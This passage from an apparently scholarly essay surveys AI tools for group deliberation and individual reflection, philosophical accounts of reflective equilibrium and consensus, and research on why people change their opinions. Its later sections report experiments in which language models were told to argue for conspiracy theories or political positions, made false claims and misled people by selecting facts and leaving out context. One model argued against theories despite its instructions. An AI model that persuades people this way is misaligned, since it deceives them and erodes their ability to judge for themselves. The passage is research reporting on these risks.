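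These checks suggest that the model applies the scheme roughly as people would. They don't confirm the difference between the arms, because the human sample contained only 36 messages from each. The training also partly overlaps with the test, since the chatbot prompts people to consider opposing arguments and the index gives them a higher score for doing so. But those who wrote alone had the same prompts and their discussions did not improve, so the prompts can't explain the whole effect.

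The separate items on the index give less support than the total. The chatbot significantly improved how well people justified their demands compared with writing alone, but its apparent effects on respect for counter-arguments and on consensus-building could be due to chance.

### Opinions changed earlier, but not more

The chatbot also affected when people changed their minds.

| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Unrelated video |
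|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Moved between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change before the discussion, in points | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average change over the whole session, in points | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The video was unrelated to the policies, so the 17.4% of people who changed their rating after watching it are a baseline for how much answers drift anyway. The chatbot led about 13 more people in every hundred than that baseline to revise their rating before the discussion. The groups that had watched the video then changed more during the discussion, and by the end all three arms had moved about equally far.

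Li and colleagues take the equal totals as a sign that the chatbot did not steer people. That inference is reasonable, though limited, and they also found no difference in the direction of change. Most participants considered the chatbot neutral, but this is weak evidence, because Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which people noticed a chatbot's bias only when it disagreed with them.

The surveys showed a similar pattern. Just before the discussion, people who had talked to the chatbot reported more empathy with their opponents than those who had written alone, and a better understanding of their opponents' reasons than either the writing or the video group. After the discussion, none of the differences between the chatbot and video groups remained significant. People in the chatbot group still felt better prepared and more empathetic than those in the writing group, but the researchers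 made 18 such comparisons at each stage without correcting for their number, so chance may explain some of these differences.

Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot gave people some of the benefits of a discussion in advance, and that people in the other two arms caught up once they had a real one. If so, ten minutes with two other people provided much of the same benefit as the chatbot, which is a problem for the view that reflection has to come first. A supporter of that view can answer that the discussion was better when people had prepared for it. Both points can be true, and which matters more depends on whether one cares more about the quality of the exchange or about what people take away from it.

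The results for writing alone fit Landemore and Mercier's warning. Participants who wrote alone took slightly more extreme positions than those who had watched the video (d = 0.14), even though they rated their own understanding of the policy lower. Li and colleagues conclude that the criticism of deliberation within applies to unaided reflection but not to reflection with a questioner. The result could also support the critics, because the reflection that helped was a kind of dialogue. The chatbot asked follow-up questions and brought up the other side, which is part of the job the critics assign to other people, though it had no position to defend.

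Information also mattered. The chatbot had no web access, so it suggested a search when someone asked a factual question. Of the 53 people who received this suggestion, 22 said they had looked something up. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.76 points before the discussion, more than people's ratings moved during the discussion itself. This resembles the result from the citizens' jury in Queensland, although the number is small and the people who searched may have been readier to change their minds. The design also relies on participants to ask factual questions. If all five participants in the voting-age example are sure that no country lets 16-year-olds vote, none of them has a reason to ask.

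The experiment adds evidence about ordinary conversation, which Tessler and colleagues never compared with the Habermas Machine. In Li and colleagues' groups, people simply talked, and the distance between the most extreme members shrank in every arm, by 0.37 points after the video, 0.45 after writing and 0.56 after the chatbot. The two projects measured convergence differently, so the amounts can't be compared. But strangers can evidently move closer together in ten minutes without a machine to write a statement of their common ground.

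### Representatives that deliberate for people

*Habermolt* takes the opposite approach and removes most of the work from the individual. An AI agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the user's views, and regularly checks for open deliberations. When its memory seems to cover the topic, it writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the candidate statements and sometimes adds one of its own. The Schulze method picks the winning statement. The user need not know about any of this, though a weekly email points out one of the agent's recent actions.

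By May 2026 the platform had hosted 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. Users can edit anything an agent has written for them, but only eight of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what the agent wrote, or may never have read it.

Some evidence suggests that the agents' opinions owed more to the language model than to the users. Opinions were more varied when the user had been interviewed about the topic. On a similarity measure where identical texts score 1, these opinions scored 0.649 against others in the same deliberation, compared with 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote unprompted. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions opened with the same four words. However, the comparison includes only 33 interview-based opinions, and similar opinions could reflect similar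 users.

*Habermolt* leaves open whether its users' own views ever change. Someone might reconsider after reading the winning statement, but when a user edits an opinion, the platform cannot tell whether they changed their mind or were correcting their agent's mistake. The system can work without improving anyone's reasoning. The interview is the one point where that reasoning might improve, and the developers suggest that future interviews could probe gaps in a user's views or bring up contradictions with earlier ones. This would prompt users to reflect at the start of a process that otherwise does not require reflection.

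### Practising on recorded voices

*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses AI to train people to find consensus. An AI interviewer recorded conversations with 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about whether companies should favour domestic applicants when hiring. A user then drafts a policy, and a language model predicts how strongly each of the 90 would support it. Clicking on one of their faces plays 60 to 90 seconds of that person explaining, in their own voice, the experiences behind their view. The user revises the draft and sees how the predictions change.

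In a trial with 44 university students, the control group could see how predicted support was distributed but could not find out who the people were or why they felt as they did. Students with the full version rated their understanding of others higher (5.60 against 4.72), and their drafts acknowledged other perspectives more often. They also scored higher on a questionnaire about "deliberation within", but in a sample this small the difference could easily be due to chance. Their drafts were not significantly better justified or more specific.

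Both groups ended with about the same predicted support, 70 to 75%, but the control group's drafts were lower in overall quality. One control student admitted to "trying to convolute the statement" instead of considering more points of view, and described adding words to mask its meaning. This is small-scale evidence that optimising a text for endorsement rewards vagueness.

Agora might improve the reasoning of the student who drafts the policy, but the 90 people whose voices the student hears gain nothing, because they each gave one interview and a model has answered for them since. That could suit the minister deciding on the voting age, who would hear why people disagree before writing a bill. Ravi and colleagues present the tool as preparation for deliberation with others, but they did not test whether it made students better at finding agreement with real people afterwards.

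Michiel Bakker helped build the Habermas Machine and co-authored Habermolt, Agora, and the experiment by Li and colleagues. The three positions in this dispute are better described as different guesses about where in the process AI does the most good than as rival camps.

### How reflectors do on the four tests

It is clearest whose judgement the AI reflector extends, because it works on one person's view at a time and that person has the final say about it. Iterated amplification and debate also start with one person, so the reflector is closer to them in this respect than the Habermas Machine is. However, the best evidence for the reflector is a score for how groups talk, which is not quite the same as a measure of any member's judgement.

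It is less certain whether the result is better by the person's own standards. Most participants agreed that the chatbot had helped them think more carefully, but they did not rate their understanding of the policy any higher than people who had watched a video rated theirs. The participant who noticed the conflict between needing health to work and having to work for health care comes closest to passing this test, because both beliefs were the participant's own. Li and colleagues did not measure how often participants noticed such conflicts or whether they resolved them.

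Reflectors are easy to follow and check. The person sees every question and supplies the answers, so no conclusion comes from a hidden step. But they can't see which questions the chatbot might have asked instead, and a model could push people in one direction just by choosing what to ask about. The summary that Revel and Pénigaud want to add would be much harder to check than the conversation.

Li and colleagues' participants had only one conversation with the chatbot. In iterated amplification, the model carries the gains from one round into the next, but with a reflector the person has to do this, for instance by remembering to ask what they are assuming when the next question comes up. Nobody has yet tested whether people do that, or whether a second conversation would add to what they gained from the first.

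## Whether agreeing on a group statement is reflection on values

Five people who disagree about the voting age might all accept the same text 15 minutes later. They may have reconsidered what matters to them, but people can also reach a shared text in other ways. Political philosophers distinguished most of these ways long before consensus-finding systems existed.

### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls proposed reflective equilibrium as a way to improve moral views that may owe too much to accident or prejudice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with considered judgements, those they make when they are calm and reasonably well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for general principles that fit and explain those judgements. When a principle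 and a judgement conflict, the person may change either one, and they continue until their principles and judgements agree.

Rawls and the philosopher Norman Daniels, who developed the method further, distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, a person finds principles that match the judgements they already had, with only small corrections. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. They may change any of their original judgements.

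Suppose Anna believes that everyone who pays tax should have a vote, but that eight-year-olds should not. She could resolve the conflict by switching to the principle that every adult should have a vote. This fits her view of eight-year-olds and her belief that 16 is too young. Her views are now consistent, so she has reached a narrow equilibrium, but she hasn't asked why adulthood should matter.

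To reach a wide equilibrium, she would have to consider alternatives to her principle. Suppose she finds the principle that people should have a vote if they live under the law and can understand the choice between parties. She prefers it to her own because it explains why eight-year-olds shouldn't vote. Then she learns that many 16-year-olds understand politics as well as many adults do, so the principle conflicts with her judgement that 16 is too young. She decides that the judgement was mostly habit and gives it up.

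A friend then points out that the new principle would let a government take the vote away from adults who fail a politics test. Anna is certain this would be wrong, partly because Southern states in the US once used literacy tests to keep black citizens from voting. This time she keeps the judgement and changes the principle. She now thinks the law should set an age at which most people can understand the choice, and give everyone above that age a vote without testing anybody.

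Daniels adds that background theories need support of their own. If Anna thought that teenagers make poor decisions only because she was convinced they shouldn't vote, that theory could not strengthen her conviction.

Critics object that beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false. Defenders reply that views people have kept after considering many arguments still deserve more trust than unexamined ones. The full process is also too demanding for anyone to complete, and Rawls himself compared his theory of justice with only a few rivals. But an AI system can prompt people to reflect in a short session, even if they don't complete the process. Anna, for example, would have reflected on her values even if she had made only one of her two revisions.

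### Five people, one statement

Suppose that Anna and four others accept the statement from the earlier example, which supports votes at 16 in local elections once schools teach more about politics. They may have changed their values or their beliefs about facts, compromised without changing their values, or agreed on the policy for different reasons. The five people might give these reports afterwards.

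| Participant | What they would report | What happened | Reflection on values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | She used to tie the vote to paying tax. That rule would include eight-year-olds, so she now ties it to being old enough to understand the choice. | Changed value | Yes |
| Ben | He thought no country let 16-year-olds vote. He has learned that Austria does, and the idea worries him less. | Changed belief about facts | Not by itself |
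| Carol | She still thinks 18 is the right age, but she can live with 16 in local elections. | Compromise | No |
| David | He has always wanted schools to teach more politics and doesn't much mind what the voting age is. | Agreement for different reasons | No |
| Ella | She asked herself whether she supports votes at 16 only because her party would gain. She decided she would support them anyway. | Value examined and kept | Yes |

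Anna's report contains what a researcher would need to identify reflection on values, because she can name the value she held, the judgement that conflicted with it and what she did about the conflict. If she said only that she now feels differently about the voting age, nobody could tell her case from Ben's. Ella's report also counts as evidence of reflection, although her position and her values haven't changed.

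Ben is the hardest to classify. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell point out that people's values are entangled with many facts, and that model builders cannot cleanly separate the two. If Ben objected to votes at 16 only because he thought them untried, the news about Austria removes his objection without changing his values. But he might notice that he still feels uneasy and realise that his real objection was something else, in which case he would have learned something about his values from a fact.

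The measures that Tessler and colleagues used in the Habermas Machine experiments could not show which of these people had reflected on their values. All five might rank the statement highly. Anna and Ben could both report more agreement with votes at 16 than before, while Ella's rating would stay the same even though she had reflected.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Political philosophers take David's kind of agreement seriously. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asks how a democracy can be stable when its citizens hold religious and moral doctrines that will never merge. He thinks free institutions make this diversity permanent, and that only oppressive state power could keep everyone committed to a single doctrine. He calls it an overlapping consensus when citizens still affirm the same basic principles of justice, each on the basis of their own doctrine.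 A Christian might support equal votes because God made everyone in his image, and a utilitarian because governments accountable to everyone make people happier.

Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that rests on people's interests and depends on circumstances staying favourable. Carol's acceptance could be such a truce. If she accepts votes at 16 in local elections only because her side would lose a fight over national ones, she has a reason to reopen the question once her side is stronger. People in an overlapping consensus support the agreed principles on moral grounds, so a shift in power gives them no such reason.

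In a footnote, Rawls explains that by free and willing agreement he means agreement that people's considered convictions support on due reflection, or in reflective equilibrium. On this account, people reflect first, and their conclusions may then overlap. The overlap alone can't show that they reflected, since David could accept the same text without thinking about it. Rawls was also writing about agreement on a society's main institutions, which is much more ambitious than agreement on who votes in local elections.

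In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that judges often agree on how a case should be decided, and on a modest reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. He calls these incompletely theorised agreements. They are common in ordinary politics too. For example, some people want to protect endangered species because they feel an obligation to nature, and others because an obscure plant might one day provide a medicine.

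One of his examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for criminal sentences. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserves, and others to choose the sentences that would best deter crime. The members disagreed about the ranking and had no good evidence on deterrence, so they based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

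Sunstein sees advantages in such agreements. They let people with little time settle a question, and people can show respect by not attacking one another's deepest commitments. The losing side loses only one decision, without being told that their whole outlook is wrong. The voting-age statement could have all these merits. But these agreements work by leaving fundamental questions alone, which makes the statement easy to accept but poor evidence that people reflected on their values.

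Sunstein also warns that agreement doesn't guarantee a good result. The Sentencing Commission, for example, may have copied the ignorance or prejudice of past judges into its guidelines. He thinks people should reason more deeply when a commitment rests on a demonstrable error or denies someone's basic dignity, or when they can't settle the problem any other way.

Even an agreement of this kind can involve some reflection. Lawyers often argue by analogy, and Sunstein points out that an analogy works only if someone can name a principle that makes the two cases alike. If one of the five asked why 16-year-olds in the UK can join the army with a parent's consent but cannot vote, the others would have to say how the two cases differ. They could do that without a theory of democracy, and it is a small part of what Anna did.

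People may also agree on little more than words. Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) describes how agreeing on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" helps people with different views write a constitution together. All five participants might accept that young people deserve a say in decisions that affect them, and still disagree about every actual election. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, found a similar problem in a public consultation that Anthropic ran on Polis to choose rules for an AI model. One of the shared "values" the consultation produced was that the AI "should always do the right thing". They question whether everyone who votes for such a comment has the same value in mind.

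### Reflection without consensus

People can therefore reach a consensus without reflecting, or reflect and end up further from one. Irving and Askell expect individuals and cultures to disagree about some actions even after ideal reflection.

They want an AI system to recognise such disagreements. It could then choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or return the question to people for more deliberation. They also think doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, but on the voting age it keeps the limit at 18, which is what one side wants.

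Some philosophers take lasting disagreement as a sign that reflective equilibrium leads to relativism, because two people could follow the method faithfully and reach opposite conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by T. M. Scanlon, who suggests that the two people look for where their reasoning diverged. They may have started with different judgements, revised different ones, or considered different principles. At each point of difference, they can ask whether either would now decide differently. If neither finds a mistake, both views may be justified.

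Scanlon's reply makes disagreement useful for reflection. If Anna and Carol compared their reasoning, they might find that Carol never considered the principle that changed Anna's mind, which would give Carol something new to think about. A statement that both can accept gives them no reason to compare.

Even if every member reflected, the discursive dilemma could still leave the group with an incoherent view.

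Group statements can also help someone outside the group reflect. Some philosophers collect the public's judgements about particular cases and revise their theories in response. The philosopher does the reflecting, because the people who supply the judgements don't adjust them to fit any principle. A minister who read the five participants' statement and rethought her own view of the voting age would be reflecting in the same way.

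### Justifying a view to other people

A follower of Habermas would object that this account makes reflection too private. For Habermas, a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion where they freely exchange reasons. One person can't run this test alone, because other people may raise objections she would never think of, and she may misunderstand what they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related complaint about the early work of Rawls and Daniels, that a philosopher who reaches equilibrium alone may have justified a view to herself but not to people who start from different judgements. By 1987, Rawls had moved partway towards this position, writing that political justification is addressed to people who disagree with us and must begin from premises they also accept.

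If the objection is right, Ella hasn't finished reflecting until someone has challenged her answer. The group is also incomplete if all five members are adults, because no 16-year-old has had the chance to tell them what they have misunderstood.

This is a good argument for including an exchange of reasons in reflection, but a much weaker one for treating agreement as the sign that reflection took place. Anna might answer every objection Carol raises and still fail to persuade her. Habermas's test also concerns what people could accept under demanding conditions, which a few minutes of private writing do not meet.

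The political theorist Chantal Mouffe goes further and rejects the hope of a rational consensus. In her view, every political consensus excludes somebody. She thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight over policy but accept each other's right to do so. They share a commitment to liberty and equality but permanently disagree about what it requires. Changing sides, she thinks, is more like a conversion than losing an argument. By her standards, a group that stays divided over the voting age has not failed, and a compromise text might hide a conflict that voters ought to see.

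Revel and Pénigaud argue, more mildly, that the public has no single will independent of the procedure used to measure it. This is another reason they would not make a summary of public opinion binding.

These are good reasons to record disagreement, but disagreement isn't evidence of reflection either, since Carol might keep opposing votes at 16 out of habit.

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for policymakers that treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting. A language model proposes stakeholders in the policy, including the main opponents, and gives each a demographic identity and a set of values. Language models then play these people in a structured debate. Every objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an unanswered objection counts as conceded. The system works out which proposals survive and reports the likely outcomes of each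 position under several value systems, one based on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. A minister deciding on the voting age, for example, could see which claims divide a simulated teacher from a simulated pensioner.

No member of the public examines their values in this process, although the minister might. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the debates carry the biases of the underlying models and that nobody should treat them as a public consultation.

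The models might also disagree for reasons unrelated to the people they portray. Shao had models re-enact a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, and they shifted less from their starting opinions than the students did. The study had only 20 students in five groups, so Shao describes this result without generalizing from it. With the logic puzzle, by contrast, the simulated groups agreed too readily.

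### Asking people which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues designed a process for asking people directly about changes in their values. They recruited 500 people representative of the US population. Each chose one of three requests that a user might send to a chatbot. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one was from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and one was from a user asking what weapons the January 6th rioters had used.

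GPT-4 interviewed the participants about what the chatbot should consider in its reply and what they pay attention to in similar choices. It then condensed each interview into a short "values card". Klingefjord and colleagues count something as a value only if the person cares about it for more than its usefulness. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend may check whether it is open and whether it is intimate enough for a real conversation, but only the second check reflects a value.

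GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and judged whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call a new value wiser if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one in that context. This might be because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or because it balances the old one against something else that matters.

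In one story, a parent moves from instilling discipline to encouraging curiosity, after realising that discipline was meant to give the child a sense of achievement and that curiosity can do this better. When a majority agreed that such a move was a gain in wisdom, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

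The method comes much closer to reflective equilibrium than a vote on a statement, because it involves judging whether there was a good reason for the change. In the voting-age case, a story might describe someone who first wants to make sure voters know enough, and later wants to help new voters learn before their first election. She has realised that she cared about knowledge because it helps people choose well, and never wanted to use it to keep anyone out. The five participants' statement also calls for more teaching about politics, but it doesn't show whether anyone reasoned this way.

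A participant who accepts such a story has recognised a possible improvement in someone else's values but need not have improved their own. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like an improvement. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know by how much. Researchers could test this by giving other participants the same two values in the opposite order, with an equally persuasive story, and seeing whether they call that change an improvement too.

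The judgements were largely consistent. The arrows contained only one small cycle, in which following them leads back to the starting value, and the researchers left out unresolved conflicts in about 4% of cases. Some of this consistency may come from GPT-4, which chose pairs of values where one could plausibly be a better version of the other.

In the surveys afterwards, 70.3% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. Participants also said they had a clearer idea of what was important to them than at the start, which is the result closest to reflection.

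Another figure is harder to interpret. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants their own value alongside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their value was in a fair position. In an appendix, the researchers describe the same 89% as people who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, but participants could accept that the ranking was reached fairly and still disagree with it.

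The final step aggregates participants' judgments. The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages, to find the winning values. If one participant judges curiosity wiser than discipline and another judges a third value wiser than curiosity, the third value gains from both votes, although neither person compared it with discipline.

Ranking values by PageRank can produce different winners from a simple count. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method brings out expertise, though it is a single example.

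They also published one full interview, with a participant who began by writing that abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked about their own life, the participant recalled thinking they were pregnant in college. They said they would have had an abortion then, but their faith had since matured and they had changed their mind. This change came before the interview, but a rating of agreement would not have revealed it.

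The chatbot then drafted a card about helping users to follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that they could not encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow a religion the participant considered false. The card's general principle conflicted with a firm judgement about particular cases, and Anna's reflection began with the same kind of conflict. The chatbot explained that the card would apply only to the participant's own conversations and, without exploring the conflict, submitted the card once the participant had agreed to it "only with fellow Christians".

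## What causes people to change their opinions in these experiments

Suppose Frank, who belongs to another group discussing the voting age, rates his support for votes at 16 as 3 out of 7 before a session with the Habermas Machine and 5 out of 7 afterwards. Supporters of AI mediation would see this as a sign of deliberation. Critics would suspect that he had only adjusted to an agreeable text, and people who prioritize individual reflection would ask whether he had thought the question through for himself. The ratings are consistent with all of these accounts, but his move towards his group counts as amplification only if better reasoning caused it. The dispute therefore depends partly on why people change their opinions.

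### Six possible causes

A participant who changes their opinion may have learned a new reason or fact, or may have gone along with the group. They may have stayed close to a fluent text because it was the first full answer they read (anchoring). The AI system may have persuaded them, and might have moved them just as easily in the other direction. Or they may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Each cause predicts a somewhat different pattern, and a suitable control can help isolate it.

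| Possible cause | Pattern it predicts | Control that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| New reasons | People move further after a sound argument than after a weak one for the same conclusion | The same statement without its reasons, or with weak ones |
| New facts | The people who move are mostly those who did not know the facts | The facts alone, with no group statement |
| Conformity | People move towards whatever they think the group believes, especially when others can see their answers | A report of the group's position that gives no reasons |
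| Anchoring on fluent text | People move towards whichever draft they happen to read and pick up its wording | The same points in clumsy prose |
| Persuasion by the AI | People move towards the side the AI argues for, whether or not it is right | An AI that argues for a side chosen at random |
| Wish to please the researchers | Answers move in the direction the study seems to favour, and drift back when somebody else asks | Different hints to different participants about what the researchers expect |

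Only new reasons and facts are likely to improve Frank's judgement, and even they may not if the reasons are bad or the supposed facts are false. The causes also overlap, because an AI system usually persuades people by giving reasons and stating facts. Researchers therefore need to find out whether its success depends on the reasons being good and the facts being true.

### Dialogues that weaken conspiracy beliefs

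*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that talking to an AI system can correct beliefs. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to their version of the theory. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic. The dialogues reduced belief in the theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Belief in conspiracy theories that the dialogues had not covered also fell.

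The researchers later had to correct their data. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers say the direction, significance and size of the results hold after the correction. The corrected data include 2,044 believers in the main analyses. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

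Follow-up experiments help narrow down the cause. *Just the facts* varied the dialogue across eight groups totalling 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested 955 people and found that the dialogues also worked when people thought the AI was human, so the effect does not seem to depend on a special trust in machines. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) even conclude that chatbots succeed despite being recognisable as AI.

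Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. Some participants only read that their claim was incorrect. This told them what the researchers thought without giving evidence, so it partly controls for the wish to please. The AI dialogues reduced confidence in the claims more than this statement did. It made no significant difference whether the AI tailored its arguments to the person's information or to their values.

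The other study, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, took place in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Its 789 participants had a five-turn conversation with a model about their theory, chatted with a model about an unrelated topic, or read a fact sheet about the attack. The conversation about their theory reduced belief more than the controls did (d = 0.38), so a general list of facts was evidently not enough to produce the same effect. The conversation may have worked better because it answered each person's own reasons, or because it was a more effective form of persuasion.

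### Dialogues that strengthen them

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with a total of 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. To isolate the effect of persuasion, the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to fact-checks. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o and measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

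| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief after arguments for the theory | Change in belief after arguments against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, people moved about as far towards mostly false theories as away from them, so a researcher could not have told from the size of the change alone which participants ended up better informed.

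The participants couldn't reliably tell either. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy higher than the arguments against it (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). They were also more likely to say that the AI had told them something new when it argued for the conspiracy. Many of the Habermas Machine's participants said in surveys that they had learned about the issue, but these results show that such reports are weak evidence of learning.

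Truth did have some advantages. Arguments against a conspiracy theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. When a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, belief fell below its starting level. Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by roughly two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory instead.

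However, accurate claims could still mislead people. With the instruction in place, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about five points. Costello and colleagues think the model did this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A group statement on the voting age could mislead people in the same way if it mentioned that Austria lets 16-year-olds vote but left out what happened to turnout there. Checking each sentence for errors would not reveal the omission.

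The fourth experiment used newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracies by 16 to 23 points when told to argue for them. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Whether an AI system improves people's beliefs therefore depends heavily on what its developers trained it to do.

### Persuasion on political issues

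Conspiracy theories are unusual because most are false, while questions such as the voting age involve values as well as facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on issues closer to the voting age. In these experiments, with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models tried to persuade people to agree with a set position on one of 707 political issues. On average, the conversations raised agreement with that position by 9.4 points out of 100, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

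The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to provide facts and evidence. Other strategies, such as framing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Personal information about the listener added less than half a point overall.

The most persuasive conditions also tended to be the least accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods were probably a by-product, since telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. People seem to respond to the amount of apparent evidence, and during a conversation they have little chance to check how much of it is true.

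The Habermas Machine writes statements and doesn't converse with anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested persuasion without conversation, by having some people only read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than the message, an advantage of about three points, which implies that the message alone moved people by about seven. The Habermas Machine's statements are shorter and are meant to win agreement, not to argue for one side, but the result shows that reading one AI-written text can shift political opinions without group deliberation.

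A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, so a wish to please is unlikely to explain the whole change. But a lasting change need not be an improvement, since the researchers chose which side the models argued for.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

AI can influence people even when it doesn't openly argue with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that tended to suggest text in favour of social media, and others had one that tended to suggest text against it. The assistant affected the opinions in the posts, which 500 independent judges assessed, and shifted the writers' answers in a survey afterwards.

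Anchoring could explain this result, but the suggested text also contained arguments, which could have given participants new reasons to change their minds. Researchers could separate the two by comparing suggestions that merely assert a view with suggestions that give reasons for it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) adds that even an assistant with no obvious agenda can influence opinions this way, because every assistant has to select some framings, examples and arguments over others.

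Participants in the Habermas Machine's procedure write their first paragraph before they see any machine-written text, so the machine cannot shape it. But it can shape their criticisms, which they write after reading its first draft. If that draft treats the voting age as a matter of how much teenagers know about politics, Frank will probably criticise what it says about knowledge, and may never raise the question of fairness.

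Style could also affect how much people trust a text. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes research by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it was badly wrong. A group statement is less chatty, but the finding shows that delivery can increase trust independently of accuracy.

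### Conformity and group polarisation

People also influence one another without any AI. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Before the participant answered, several of Asch's assistants, posing as other participants, all gave the same wrong answer. Participants repeated it about a third of the time, although people who answered alone almost never made a mistake. Participants conformed much less when one assistant gave the correct answer, or when they could write their answers privately.

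Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, who ran a similar experiment in 1955, distinguished two motives. People may change their answers to fit in, or because they treat other people's answers as evidence. The second motive can be sensible. If four careful people disagree with Frank about whether Austria lets 16-year-olds vote, he has some reason to doubt his memory. But if he adopted their answer for that reason, he would understand the question no better than before.

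Group polarisation can also shift opinions. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked French students for their private opinions of President de Gaulle and of Americans. The students then discussed each item until they agreed on a rating, and afterwards gave their private opinions again. They were fairly positive about de Gaulle and fairly negative about Americans at first, and both tendencies became stronger.

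One explanation for these changes is that members of a group that leans one way mostly hear arguments for that side. Hearing new arguments may therefore not improve a person's judgement. Each argument might be sound, but the person could still become too confident because they missed most of the arguments for the other side. To count the change as an improvement, a researcher would have to look at the arguments the person didn't hear as well as those they did.

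Enríquez and colleagues write that deliberation makes people more moderate through reflection rather than pressure to conform. They cite a theory of reasoning for this claim, not an experiment that separated the two causes. They also list peer pressure within political communities among the obstacles to good online deliberation, so they would presumably agree that the design of a process determines how much people conform.

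In the Habermas Machine experiments, Tessler and colleagues found that participants' ratings moved closer together and, on average, towards the side that had the majority at the start. Polarisation predicts this, but it could also happen through conformity or because the majority had better reasons.

### What the slant check rules out

Tessler and colleagues directly tested one rival explanation, that the machine's statements leaned to one side and moved people's opinions in that direction. They measured the lean on their scale from disagreement to agreement. A program turned each text into a list of 768 numbers and placed it between a sentence that plainly disagreed with the proposal and one that plainly agreed. A group's slant score was the share of its statements that fell on a given side of the members' median opinion.

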